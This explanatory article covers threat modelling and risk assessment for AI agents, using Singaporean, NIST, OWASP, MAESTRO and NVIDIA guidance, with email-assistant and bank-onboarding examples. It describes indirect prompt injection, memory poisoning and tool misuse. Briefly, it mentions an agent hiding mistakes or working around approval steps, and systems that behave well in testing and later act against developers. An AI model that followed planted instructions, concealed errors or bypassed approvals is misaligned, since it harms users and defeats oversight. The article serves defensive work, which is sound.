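# Threat modelling for AI agents and its relation to risk assessment

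## What threat modelling and risk assessment mean for an AI agent

Threat modelling is the systematic work of finding how someone could attack a system, or how the system could fail by itself. Its written result, the threat model, describes harmful events and the steps that lead to them. Risk assessment starts from events like these and estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. These estimates help the people responsible for the system decide what to deal with first, because nobody has the time or money to remove every weakness. Both practices developed in computer security, well before language models could act on their own. Governments now recommend them for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools, and often to memory, that plan and act over several steps towards a goal.

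### The parts of an agent

An AI agent that manages somebody's email might summarise the new messages each morning, answer the routine ones and put meetings in the calendar. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy such systems, gives a usable breakdown of an agent's components.

The model is the central component. It takes in text and produces text, including the plan for a task. The instructions set out its role and limits; for example, the company that runs the email assistant might forbid it to delete messages. Memory holds what the assistant keeps between conversations, such as the user's habit of declining Friday meetings. Tools are functions the model can call to act on something outside itself, such as searching the mailbox, sending a message or creating a calendar entry.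 One agent can also serve as a tool for another. Protocols are standard formats for communication between agents and tools, such as the AI company Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), or between one agent and another. IMDA's current list adds logging and controls, such as a rule that a person must approve certain actions.

Two agents with the same parts can differ greatly in what they can do. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the extent to which it decides for itself how to reach the goal. The company would shrink the assistant's action-space by removing its send function. Making the user approve every outgoing message instead would reduce the assistant's autonomy without changing its action-space.

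Most of the risks of AI agents already existed in earlier systems. Agents are software built on language models, as IMDA points out, so they inherit the flaws of ordinary software and the models' tendency to make things up. Access to tools makes the resulting mistakes more harmful. A chatbot that misreads a message gives its user a bad summary, while the email assistant may send a confidential reply to the wrong client and be unable to recall it.

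The weakness that will come up most often is that a model can follow instructions in material it reads instead of those from its user or operator. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in that material. Suppose a stranger sends the user a message that includes instructions for the assistant. When the user asks for the morning summary, the assistant opens the message, treats the stranger's instructions as part of its task, and forwards private correspondence to an outside address, without the stranger needing the user's password.

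This can work because the operator's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's message all reach the model as text in one stream. SQL injection is an older, similar attack in which someone types database commands into a form field. Programmers can reliably prevent it by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data. Training can make a model better at ignoring planted instructions but can't guarantee that it always will. The term "prompt injection" also covers a user typing something meant to override the operator's rules. The stranger's version, often called indirect prompt injection, is more troublesome for agents because the victim has done nothing unusual.

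### From threat source to residual risk

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) presented the subject's vocabulary in a single diagram in its *Guide to Cyber Threat Modelling* (February 2021). CSA wrote the guide mainly for owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services, and lists it on its *Supplementary references* page as a supplement to its guide on risk assessment.

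In the diagram, a threat source initiates a threat event, which exploits a vulnerability and causes an impact. Risk is a function of impact and likelihood. Controls mitigate the risk, and what remains is the residual risk. In the text of the guide, CSA defines the vector as the route by which the threat source reaches its target.

| Term | Meaning | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threat source | Whoever or whatever starts a threat event | A stranger who wants the user's private mail |
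| Vector | The route from the threat source to the target | An incoming message |
| Threat event | An event in which a threat source acts on an asset in a way that could cause harm | The stranger's planted instructions lead the assistant to forward private mail |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that a threat source could exploit | The model does not reliably tell a stranger's text from its user's request |
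| Impact | How much harm follows | The stranger reads a confidential contract |
| Likelihood | The chance that the event starts and then does harm | Depends on who would want the mail, and on how often the model falls for such a message |
| Control | A measure that makes a threat event less likely or less harmful | The user must approve any message to a new address |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once controls are in place | The user approves a bad message without reading it |

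The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats likelihood as a combination of the chance that somebody or something sets the event off within a stated period and the chance that harm then follows. The distinction matters because controls affect different parts of the risk. A mail filter that catches the stranger's message stops the event near its start. An approval step is meant to prevent harm after the event has begun. Denying the assistant access to old correspondence may not change either chance much, but it reduces the loss.

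"Threat source" is also a broader term than "attacker". CSA's text uses the term "threat actor" for a person or entity responsible for an event that could cause harm. NIST counts human error, equipment and software failures, and natural disasters as threat sources alongside hostile attacks, and notes that several sources can produce the same event. NIST's term fits agents better. The user's private mail may leak because a stranger planted instructions, the user worded a request carelessly, or the model picked the wrong recipient without anyone interfering. An owner who lists only attackers will miss the last two causes.

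In the first version of its framework, IMDA told organisations to expect some residual risk however well they choose and limit their agents, and to decide whether they can tolerate it.

The parts of CSA's scheme came from two decades of earlier work. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE, a mnemonic for six kinds of threat, for Microsoft's product teams. Their paper, *The threats to our products* (1999), recommended using it while a product was still in design. According to *20 Years of STRIDE*, by the security specialist Shostack, the paper ran in an internal Microsoft journal and was not public for more than a decade. Also in 1999, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier published his account of attack trees, diagrams that start from the attacker's goal and branch into ways of reaching it. In 2011 the defence company Lockheed Martin introduced the kill chain, which divides an intrusion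 into successive stages. NIST's manual followed in September 2012, replacing a 2002 edition, and it supplies much of the language of likelihood and impact.

### The claimed relation, and its move to AI agents

CSA used the diagram to argue that threat modelling improves risk assessment. According to the guide, threat modelling generates "contextualised threat events with well-described sequence of actions", meaning events that are specific to the system and include the steps an attacker might take. CSA argues that having more relevant events makes the risk assessment more rigorous, which gives the owner more targeted controls and an effective layered defence, with several controls at different stages so that others can still stop an attack if one fails.

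A sequence of weaknesses is more useful than a list, mainly for a reason NIST had already given. An attacker can reach some vulnerabilities only after exploiting others, so it is more useful to analyse a set of them together than one at a time. The email assistant, for example, is there to read mail, including mail from strangers, and its ability to forward attachments is convenient as long as only the user can direct it. Somebody who rates these two features separately may give both a low score, but together they could let a stranger send a message that makes the assistant forward the user's contracts. The sequence also shows where a defence could go: before the assistant reads the message, between reading and acting, or when it sends the attachment.

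The guide links its claim to three common mistakes. Owners focus only on whatever threat is in the news, address the first stage of an attack but neglect the later ones, or treat the threat model as finished once it is written. CSA's answer to the first two is to describe the sequence of events in an attack, and its answer to the third is to update the threat model regularly.

Five years later the claim reappeared in guidance on AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, gives the launch date as 22 January 2026 and describes the framework as a world first. The framework has a box headed "The relationship between threat modelling and risk assessment", in which IMDA repeated CSA's sentences almost word for word and marked them as adapted from the 2021 guide. IMDA dropped the references to the three mistakes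 but kept the instruction to update the threat model regularly. The box is unchanged in the current version, 1.5, which IMDA published on 20 May 2026 and updated on 5 June. IMDA refers readers to CSA's addendum on agents, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), for the procedure itself. CSA has released the addendum for public consultation.

The relation between threat modelling and risk assessment that Singapore now recommends for agents rests on an argument about conventional systems. One of the guide's two sample threat models covers a web application with a database, and the other covers an industrial control system. Neither CSA nor IMDA offers measurements showing that organisations that model threats this way rate risks better or suffer fewer losses. The argument is sensible, and most of it does not depend on the type of software, but two things change when the system is an agent.

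The web application in CSA's example passes requests from server to server along routes its programmers laid down, so an analyst can draw them. An agent chooses at least some of its own steps, and IMDA warns that more autonomy makes errors harder to predict. It may be impossible to list in advance every sequence an agent could follow, in which case the threat model will cover only a sample of them. IMDA also carried over the word "attacker" from 2021, but elsewhere its framework lists harms that need no attacker, such as an agent booking a medical appointment for the wrong date. For the relation between threat modelling and risk assessment to hold for agents, it has to cover sequences that begin with a mistake.

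Each step of the claim can also fail while the others hold, whether or not AI is involved. An analyst may describe an attack sequence well and still have no good basis for saying how likely it is. NIST cautions that risk assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement". An owner may rate the risk correctly and then buy a control that does not work.

### Neighbouring activities

Authorities disagree about where threat modelling stops and risk assessment begins. NIST's glossary entry *threat modeling* defines the activity as "a form of risk assessment", and one of NIST's definitions of risk assessment includes threat and vulnerability analyses. Singapore treats the threat model as an input to the risk assessment. In the UK, the Government Security Group's *Performing threat modelling*, guidance for teams that run government services, places threat modelling after a threat assessment,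 which gathers information on the motivation, intent and capability of possible attackers.

The labels matter little, but the Singaporean division has a practical advantage. Two people can agree that a stranger's message could lead the email assistant to forward private mail, and can check the list of such events for gaps, while they still disagree about whether the chance is one in ten or one in a thousand. If the threat model and the rating are a single exercise, a dispute about the numbers easily becomes a dispute about the whole analysis.

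Vulnerability scanning is a narrower job. A scanner compares a system with a catalogue of known flaws, such as an outdated library or a port left open. Scanning takes little effort, so owners can run it every night. On the email assistant, it might find an old version of the mail software. It would probably not flag the combination of reading strangers' mail and sending mail unsupervised, because both features are working as intended and no catalogue lists them as flaws.

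Red teaming means that people attack the system with its owner's permission. A successful attack, such as getting the assistant to forward private mail, proves that the threat is possible, which a threat model cannot do. The owner learns less if the testers fail, because they may have run out of time or ideas. A threat model helps testers decide what to try, and their results show which of its sequences work in practice. The threat model can also come much earlier, because it needs only a design, while a red team needs something to attack. IMDA's framework makes both regular duties of an organisation's cybersecurity team.

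### Two other things people call a "threat model"

In machine-learning research, a threat model is usually a statement of assumptions about the attacker. In a paper on defending agents against prompt injection, for example, the attacker might be able to write one incoming email but not change the operator's instructions or see the model's internal numbers, and might succeed only if the agent sends a message to a chosen address. Researchers then measure how often attacks succeed under those conditions. The success rate is meaningless without these assumptions, but they cover only one attacker and often one stage of an attack. A defence that stops nearly every attack in the experiment may do much worse against someone who can send fifty emails, or who can see which attempts failed and adjust the next one. For the owner of a real assistant, the first thing to check is whether the paper's attacker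 resembles anyone who might write to that assistant.

People who study the largest risks from AI use "threat model" to mean an account of how a catastrophe could happen. In one such account, developers train a system that ends up with goals they did not intend. It behaves well during testing, then acts against the developers once it has enough access to succeed. In another, a model helps someone with little training make a biological weapon. Like attack sequences, these accounts describe a series of events that ends in harm. But they usually concern a class of systems, some of which nobody has built yet, so there is no map of components to start from and little past evidence for estimating likelihood.

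The three uses overlap when the agent itself is the threat source. For example, an email assistant might conceal a mistake from its user or work around an approval step to finish a task. This behaviour belongs in its owner's threat model as an ordinary entry, with a vector, a vulnerability and an impact. Someone who studies catastrophic risks may see the same incident as a small, early instance of the catastrophe they fear, but the owner can record it without deciding whether that view is right.

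## Mapping an agent's workflows, trust boundaries and untrusted data

Before listing what might go wrong with the email assistant, an analyst needs to decide what counts as part of it and find out how information moves through it. CSA's *Guide to Cyber Threat Modelling* (2021) calls these steps scope definition and system decomposition, and makes them the first two of its four. Most of the advice applies to agents with little change. It is harder to follow when an agent chooses its own route through the components, because that route doesn't exist until the agent runs.

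### Drawing the map

To define the scope, the analyst draws a perimeter around the system. CSA includes whatever the system needs to run, such as servers, databases and workstations, and whatever protects it, such as firewalls. The analyst collects this information from design documents, operating manuals and interviews with the system's administrators. CSA warns that owners who leave the scope vague may identify threats that are irrelevant or don't exist.

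For the email assistant, the perimeter would include the model, its instructions, the memory, the tools, the approval screen and the logs. People who write to the user are outside, but they still appear on the map because their messages cross the perimeter. The model is harder to place if the company rents it from an AI provider, because the company can't inspect it. But the assistant can't do anything without the model, so by CSA's test it belongs inside. The company can record whatever it doesn't know about the model, such as how the provider trained it, as an assumption.

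Decomposition usually produces a data-flow diagram. These diagrams date from the 1970s, according to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Modeling Systems*, and still have no formal standard for their shapes. In CSA's version, a rectangle stands for a person or outside system, a circle for a process that transforms data or controls something, two concentric circles for a cluster of processes, and a cylinder for a data store. Arrows show where data goes.

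On the email assistant's diagram, the user and the outside correspondents would be rectangles, the mailbox, calendar and memory would be cylinders, and the model and each tool would be circles. One arrow runs from the correspondents to the mailbox, another from the mailbox through the search tool to the model, and a third from the model through the send tool to the outside world. Together, the arrows show that a stranger's text may influence an outgoing message without the user being involved.

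A drawing this simple leaves a lot out, so the *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from W3C, the web standards body, also calls for a dictionary that describes each component and flow. The guide is written for people developing specifications. The UK Health Security Agency's *Threat modelling deliverables* says the diagram itself should show how sensitive the data is. The finished map shows where each threat occurs. In the UK Government Cyber Unit's *Secure by Design Example Threat Model*, which concerns a fictional government department, the diagram shows 14 threat events.

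CSA marks trust boundaries with dashed lines wherever the level of trust changes along a flow. These points are harder to locate in an agent because the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's message as a single stream, though they warrant different levels of trust. A cautious analyst will draw a boundary where each text enters and trust the model's output no more than the least trustworthy text the model has received.

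Analysts also need to check permissions at each boundary. If the assistant logs in to the mail server with a company account that can open every employee's mailbox, one employee's request could reach mail that this employee has no right to see. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a playbook for agents, treats this as a trust boundary problem and tells analysts to check whether the agent carries the user's identity across each boundary. The arrow on the diagram looks the same either way, so analysts have to record the answer in the dictionary.

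The analyst also has to decide which parts of the system matter most. CSA counts data or a function as critical if it is essential to the organisation's mission or would be of special interest to an attacker. These two criteria can identify different assets. The company might worry most about the assistant losing calendar entries, while an attacker would rather have the stored credential, never seen by users, that gives the assistant access to the mailbox. The playbook recommends following each critical asset from its creation through storage, transmission and processing to its deletion. Following a set of confidential contracts, for example, might reveal copies in the assistant's memory and logs.

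### Why autonomy makes the map harder to complete

The more choices the model makes, the less of an agent's execution path an analyst can map in advance. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* sorts systems into four autonomy levels on this basis.

| Level | How the system reaches its next step | NVIDIA's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One request leads to one call to one model | A service that runs a single model |
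| 1 | Several calls follow an order the developer fixed in advance | A pipeline for virtual drug screening |
| 2 | The model chooses, but only at decision points the developer fixed | A system that retrieves company documents to help answer questions |
| 3 | The model freely calls tools, revises its plan and decides when to stop | An agent that operates a computer |

One product can contain workflows at several levels, so it makes sense to grade each workflow separately. The email assistant works at level 0 when it summarises a message the user has pasted in. A morning routine that always fetches the new mail, summarises each message and then combines the summaries is level 1. It becomes level 2 if the model also sorts each message into "routine" or "needs the user" and the software handles the two groups differently. The assistant works at level 3 when the user asks it to arrange next week's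 trip and it searches, writes to people, reads their answers and changes its plan.

At level 2, nobody knows which path a request will take until the system runs, but every possible path is on the diagram. NVIDIA describes the workflow as a directed acyclic graph, so the arrows never lead back to an earlier point. A request that passes three decision points with two options at each can take at most eight paths, and an analyst can check all of them for places where untrusted data reaches something dangerous.

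In a level 3 system, the model works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing what to do next. With five tools and ten steps, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million, possible sequences of tool calls, even ignoring differences in what the model writes in each call. Without a limit on the number of steps, the number of sequences is infinite. NVIDIA concludes that it generally isn't practical to list the paths in advance or to predict which one a given input will produce.

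In NVIDIA's early experience of securing these systems, most of the risk lay in the tools, so a higher autonomy level does not by itself mean more risk. A fully autonomous agent with no sensitive tools can be fairly safe if somebody checks its output before using it, and a fixed workflow with a sensitive tool can be fairly safe if untrusted data never reaches that tool. NVIDIA contrasts its levels with a scale from the AI company Hugging Face that grades tool use and complexity together. The Hugging Face scale is quicker to apply, but separating the two is more useful for threat modelling because removing a tool and simplifying a workflow are different fixes, and the owner needs to know which one would help.

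### Following untrusted data

In its addendum on agents, CSA advises owners to map agentic workflows to find where threat actors could exploit vulnerabilities. CSA also introduces taint tracing, which is marking untrusted data where it enters and following everything it touches. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG, 2026) welcomed the idea in its consultation response but asked CSA for more guidance on it.

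The technique starts with a list of entry points. For each source the agent reads, the analyst asks who can write to it. Strangers can send email to the mailbox, and anyone can publish a web page. Only the operator should be able to change the assistant's instructions, so the analyst initially treats those as clean.

Under NVIDIA's rule, once untrusted data enters, the untrusted mark spreads to every downstream model and its output, and to every downstream tool and its actions. A summary of a stranger's message is therefore as untrusted as the message. Most summaries are harmless, but the analyst can't tell from the diagram which ones aren't, so the rule covers them all.

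The last step is to look for sensitive tools that a marked flow can reach. NVIDIA counts a tool as potentially sensitive if it needs the user's delegated authority, as when making a purchase or sending an email, or if it changes something physical, such as a thermostat setting. When a marked flow reaches one of these tools, the system should block the action or ask a person to authorise it again.

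An analyst can do all this on paper for levels 1 and 2, before the system exists. Sometimes the exercise suggests an easy fix. For example, if a level 1 workflow reads a web page and then performs a sensitive action that doesn't depend on the page, the developer can swap the two steps.

NVIDIA calls taint tracing at level 3 "almost intractable" in the general case, but recommends it for level 3 systems. These positions are consistent if we distinguish tracing at design time from tracing while the agent runs. In a design-time diagram, the loop lets data from any tool pass through the model to any other tool. If one source is untrusted, the analyst has to mark everything downstream of the model as tainted, and the diagram no longer helps distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones.

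While an agent runs, the software only needs to record whether that run has read anything untrusted, so nobody has to list every path the agent could take. Suppose a user asks the agent to move a meeting and tell a colleague. If the agent has read only the user's request and a calendar that outsiders can't edit, the software lets it send the message. If it has also opened a stranger's email, the software marks the run and asks the user before sending.

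Taint tracing helps more when the agent can often finish a task without reading anything untrusted. An agent preparing a morning summary starts by reading new mail, so the run is tainted almost at once and the user must approve every sensitive action after that. NVIDIA regards such blanket approval as a last resort. Repeated approvals can also tire the user. IMDA warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily, and a user who has approved forty harmless messages may not read the next one closely.

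The software could mark individual pieces of data as tainted instead of the whole run, so that a tainted summary doesn't cause an unrelated calendar entry to be marked too. This works when ordinary code keeps the pieces apart. Once both have passed through the same model, it is hard to tell which influenced the result, so a cautious system will mark everything the model produces.

NVIDIA recommends sanitising untrusted data, which means cleaning it so that it can no longer do harm. Sanitising can justify removing a mark, depending on how it is done. If code reduces an email to a meeting date and rejects anything that isn't a date, the result can't contain instructions, although the date may still be false. Free text is much harder to clean, because the cleaner has to recognise instructions in ordinary language. If a second language model does the cleaning, it also reads the untrusted text,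 so its output should stay marked unless there is a good reason to trust it.

### A client onboarding system

The use cases in CSA's addendum include automated client onboarding, which is a hard case for taint tracing because most of the information comes from someone the organisation doesn't know yet.

Suppose a small bank builds a simple version. An applicant fills in a form and uploads an identity document and proof of address. A model copies the details from the documents into the customer record. Ordinary software looks up the applicant's name on a sanctions list, and a search tool collects news about the applicant. A second model reads all of this along with the bank's policy, writes a risk summary, and sends the case either to the ordinary review team or to specialists. A staff member reads the summary and decides whether to approve the application. If they approve it, the software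 opens the account.

This is a level 2 workflow, since the model's only choice is between two review teams. The analyst can draw both routes and mark the untrusted sources, which are the form, the documents and the news pages. The bank's policy is trustworthy as long as only staff can edit it. The sanctions list is trustworthy too, but the lookup result is not entirely trustworthy, because the applicant supplies the name and may avoid a match by giving a false one.

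| Flow | Untrusted data? | Passes through a model? | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form to customer record | Yes | No | A change to the record |
| Documents to customer record | Yes | Yes | A change to the record |
| Sanctions lookup to summary | Yes, through the name | Yes | The decision on the account |
| Documents and news to summary | Yes | Yes | The decision on the account |
| Bank's policy to summary | No | Yes | The decision on the account |

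Four of the five flows are tainted, so the bank needs more than the taint mark to decide where to look first. According to NVIDIA, a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool is particularly risky when it passes through a language model. The form goes through ordinary software, which can check that a date of birth is a date. The documents and news pages contain free text, which a model reads. The sanctions lookup also reaches a model, but it contributes only a name and a result.

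That leaves two places that deserve attention. One is where the first model writes to the customer record, because no person reviews the uploaded document's effect on the record before the change is made. The other is the risk summary, which is tainted. The diagram shows a member of staff between the summary and the account, but if that reviewer reads nothing else, the applicant's documents may have shaped everything the reviewer knows about the case.

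Existing customers' records are probably the bank's most valuable asset, and in this design neither model can read them. If the bank tried to improve the design by giving the second model a tool for finding related accounts, that model would have access to both untrusted documents and other people's financial details, and the bank would have to redraw the map.

If the second model had more autonomy and could decide which searches to run and when to stop, a news page could influence every later search, and the system would be at level 3. Memory shared between cases would carry the problem from one applicant to the next. The software would have to store the mark with each remembered note. Otherwise, text from an applicant's document would look like the bank's own knowledge when a model next read it.

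### MAESTRO's seven layers

A data-flow diagram shows how information moves through a running system, but it is less good at showing what the system is built on. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body separate from Singapore's CSA), Huang (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that divides an agent's surroundings into seven layers and identifies threats in each. He argues that older methods such as STRIDE are a reasonable starting point but don't handle unpredictable agents, attacks on machine-learning models or interactions between agents well.

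| Layer | What belongs there | In the bank's system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | Language models and the services that run them | The models that read documents and write summaries |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and retrieval systems | Uploaded documents and the bank's policy |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that runs the agent and defines its tools | The workflow and the search tool |
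| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Computers, networks and storage | The bank's cloud servers |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | The case log and the reviewer's screen |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access controls and policy rules, which cut across the other layers | Staff logins and the rule on who may approve an account |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, other agents and outside services | Applicants, news sites and the sanctions-list provider |

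Working through the layers is likely to reveal threats that a data-flow diagram misses. Huang's examples include malicious code in a library the agent framework uses, tampered evaluation results, and logs that expose sensitive data. The bank's diagram wouldn't show the library, because no applicant's data flows from it. A diagram could include how developers build and test the system, but people tracing customer data seldom draw that part.

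The layers are worse at showing order and trust. The bank's policy and an applicant's uploaded documents both belong to layer 2, although the bank wrote the policy and a stranger supplied the documents. The most important trust boundary in the system therefore falls inside a layer. The table doesn't show this boundary, or that the documents reach the summary before a person makes the decision.

Risks in agents often arise between components, which favours mapping flows. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack* describes work by NVIDIA and the security company Lakera AI on risks that appear when models, tools, data sources and memory interact. The work includes a case study of an NVIDIA research assistant. MAESTRO can also cover risks of this kind. In the *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, the analyst assigns components to layers, then maps data flows,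 trust boundaries and the movement of important assets. After this mapping, the analyst checks each layer against a list of agent threats from the security nonprofit OWASP and looks for threats that span several layers.

For a small team, it seems sensible to draw the flows first and then use the layers to check for anything the drawing left out. Starting with the layers risks producing a long list of generic threats before anyone has worked out whether a stranger's text can reach the account decision.

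### Software the buyer cannot see into

All of this assumes the analyst can find out how the system works. A company that buys the email assistant as a hosted service usually can't, because the vendor runs the model, memory and tools on its own computers and may treat the design as a trade secret.

The buyer still knows which permissions it granted when it connected the assistant to its mailboxes, what material goes in, and which actions the product can take. CSA's addendum bases risk assessment on an agent's capabilities, many of which a buyer can list without seeing the architecture. The buyer can draw the whole product on the diagram as a single pair of concentric circles, CSA's symbol for a cluster of processes, with its own data on one side and the permitted actions on the other.

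Taint tracing works on this crude map too. NVIDIA advises that once untrusted data may have entered an agentic system, an adversary could control any later action. If the assistant reads outside mail and can send and delete messages, the buyer should assume that a stranger could influence which messages it sends and deletes. This is too pessimistic if the vendor has separated reading from sending very well, but the buyer can't confirm that from outside, and the assumption at least shows which permissions to question.

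The buyer can turn gaps in the map into questions for the vendor. These might include whether the product keeps memory separate between customers, which other companies receive the data, and whether the software tracks untrusted content while the agent runs. IMDA advises organisations to define responsibilities clearly with external vendors, and a contract can specify who must answer such questions and who must report design changes. The threat model should record the answers as dated statements from the vendor, because the buyer hasn't observed how the product works. If the vendor shares its own data-flow diagram in confidence, the buyer can replace some of those statements with analysis. If the vendor won't answer, the buyer can keep the pessimistic map and decide whether the assistant is still worth connecting to the mailbox.

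## Identifying threats to an agent, including the agent itself

Once the map is finished, the analyst writes down what could go wrong at each point on it. CSA's *Guide to Cyber Threat Modelling* splits this work into two tasks. For each component, the analyst looks for vectors, or routes in, and then lists the threat events each vector makes possible.

The email assistant's memory has at least two vectors. A stranger could plant a false fact through the note the model saves after reading their message, and a dishonest employee could read everybody's notes through the administrator's login to the database. The list should have an entry for each, stating who or what starts the event, which component it affects and what harm follows, because an entry that says only "memory risk" is too vague to rate.

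CSA also recommends threat intelligence, meaning reports on what attackers are currently doing, but warns that a team with too many feeds gets tired of examining them. Most people still find it hard to produce a good list of threats from scratch, so analysts work from a handful of categories, such as STRIDE, or a longer catalogue of known threats.

### STRIDE and lateral movement

Each of STRIDE's six letters stands for a kind of threat. In 2019, Muckin and Fitch proposed a seventh, lateral movement, because intruders rarely stop at the first machine they reach. CSA chose the extended version, STRIDE-LM, for its guide because it considered the method simple and systematic.

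| Category | Meaning | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A rogue program presents itself to the assistant as the calendar tool |
| Tampering | Modifying something without authorisation | A stranger gets a false note into memory, saying that an outside address belongs to the finance team |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | The user denies approving a message, and the log doesn't record who approved it |
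| Information disclosure | Showing information to people with no right to see it | The assistant quotes a confidential contract in a reply to a supplier |
| Denial of service | Making a service unusable | A flood of long messages uses up the budget for model calls, so the morning summary never arrives |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining more access than one's authorisation allows | A colleague's meeting request leads the assistant to search a mailbox the colleague can't open |
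| Lateral movement | Moving through a network towards something valuable | Somebody who controls the assistant uses its login to reach the company's file store |

The analyst goes through the categories for every component. The assistant has about eight components (the model, its instructions, the memory, three tools, the approval screen and the logs), which makes about 56 questions. Many have dull answers, but asking them all makes the analyst examine parts that seem harmless, such as the logs.

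CSA warns against treating this as an exercise in sorting threats into categories. A single attack can fall into several categories, as when somebody uses a stolen login (spoofing) to read a database (information disclosure), and it matters little which one the analyst chooses. Owners who already have a list of threats can check it against the categories to look for omissions.

### Four catalogues of threats

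STRIDE-LM leaves the analyst to think of the actual events. Catalogues supply them, but the main ones for agents start from different places.

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) lists threats and suggested mitigations. The first version had 15 entries, and version 1.1, from December 2025, has 17. The last two cover compromised suppliers and insecure protocols between agents. OWASP includes only threats that are new with agents or take a different form in them, and refers readers to its other lists for the rest. An analyst who used only this list could overlook an unpatched mail server. OWASP also groups the threats under questions about the agent, such as whether it decides its own steps or relies on stored memory, so an analyst can skip the groups that don't apply.

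The second catalogue, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, is a shorter list of priorities. It presents all ten entries as reflecting the experience of early adopters and ties six of them to named incidents. It names no incident for identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures or the exploitation of human trust. These four may still be important, but an owner should know that the evidence behind the list is uneven.

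MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, run by the US nonprofit MITRE. It uses the layout of MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue, in which a tactic is what the attacker wants at a given moment, such as getting in or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS is useful for working out what an attacker might do next, but less useful for failures that involve no attacker.

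The fourth catalogue, in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), comes from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. It starts from capabilities, the actions an agent can take by itself, such as running code or making payments. Khoo, Foo and Lee argue that tools are a poor starting point because many tools do the same job, while one tool may do several. They also consider OWASP's work, MAESTRO and NVIDIA's taint tracing too complex for developers without security training.

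Each risk in their register combines an element of the system, a failure mode and at least one resulting hazard, such as a data breach or harm to a user. The element is the component, design feature or capability where the risk originates. The failure mode is agent failure, external manipulation, or the malfunction of a tool or resource. For example, an agent that manages files might overwhelm a database with repeated queries. The element is the file management capability, the failure mode is agent failure, and the hazard is disruption to an application.

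The framework has 20 elements and three failure modes, which gives 60 pairs to consider even before hazards are included. Some pairs make no sense, so Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only the risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps the register manageable but leaves out risks that haven't happened yet and that no researcher has demonstrated.

To see how the catalogues differ, suppose again that a stranger's message leads the email assistant to forward private mail.

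| Catalogue | Where the event appears |
|---|---|
| OWASP's 17 threats | Under goal manipulation, and again under tool misuse |
| OWASP's Top 10 | Under agent goal hijack |
| MITRE ATLAS | As a prompt injection technique, followed by one for getting data out |
| GovTech's framework | As external manipulation of a capability, with a data breach as the hazard |

### How some of the threats work

Memory poisoning means putting false or malicious information into what an agent remembers. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel agent until its memory records charter flights as free, and the agent then books them without taking payment. The harm can occur long after the false information is planted. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a talk on the Top 10, describes an attack on the long-term memory of Google's Gemini that affected its answers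 weeks later. An investigator who looks only at the conversation in which the harm occurred may find nothing suspicious. If several users share a memory, one person's false entry can also affect the others.

In tool misuse, an agent does harm with tools it has permission to use. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an agent with a tool for deleting old records. An attacker leads it to treat current records as old, so it deletes them and emails a summary of the deletions to an outsider. An ordinary permission check would allow every step, because the agent may delete records and send email, and the check doesn't examine why it does so. OWASP adds that an agent can combine tools in ways that get around the restrictions on each, for instance by fetching sensitive data with one tool and including it in an answer that others can read.

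A cascading failure may not need an attacker. In Sotiropoulos's example, a company uses several agents to defend its network. One mistakes ordinary traffic for a coordinated attack, the next accepts the alert as fact, and others take the company offline by shutting down systems and isolating parts of the network. OWASP describes a version of this failure inside a single agent, which stores a false statement in memory and later relies on it. For example, the email assistant might wrongly note that a client has changed jobs, and a week later cite that note as a reason not to reply.

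The last example concerns the person who approves the agent's actions. A poisoned memory entry leads an assistant to tell a finance employee that a fraudulent supplier payment complies with company policy, and the employee approves it. This differs from approval fatigue because the employee may have read every word. Careful review gives little protection if all of the reviewer's evidence comes from the agent.

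These threats overlap. In the payment example, the employee's trust becomes a problem only after memory poisoning has occurred. An analyst therefore can't meaningfully compare two systems by counting the threats listed for each.

### Whether STRIDE still fits

Huang, who described MAESTRO, finds STRIDE inadequate for agents, and so do Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *ASTRIDE*, adds a category to STRIDE, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. These include prompt injection, poisoning an agent's context, unsafe tool calls and subverting its reasoning.

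Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* makes a similar case against classic threat modelling, though it doesn't mention STRIDE, which Microsoft developed. An AI system can produce different outputs from the same input, so an analyst has to consider a range of behaviour, including rare and severe outcomes. Models also tend to follow whatever instructions they receive, and tools and memory let one failure quickly lead to others.

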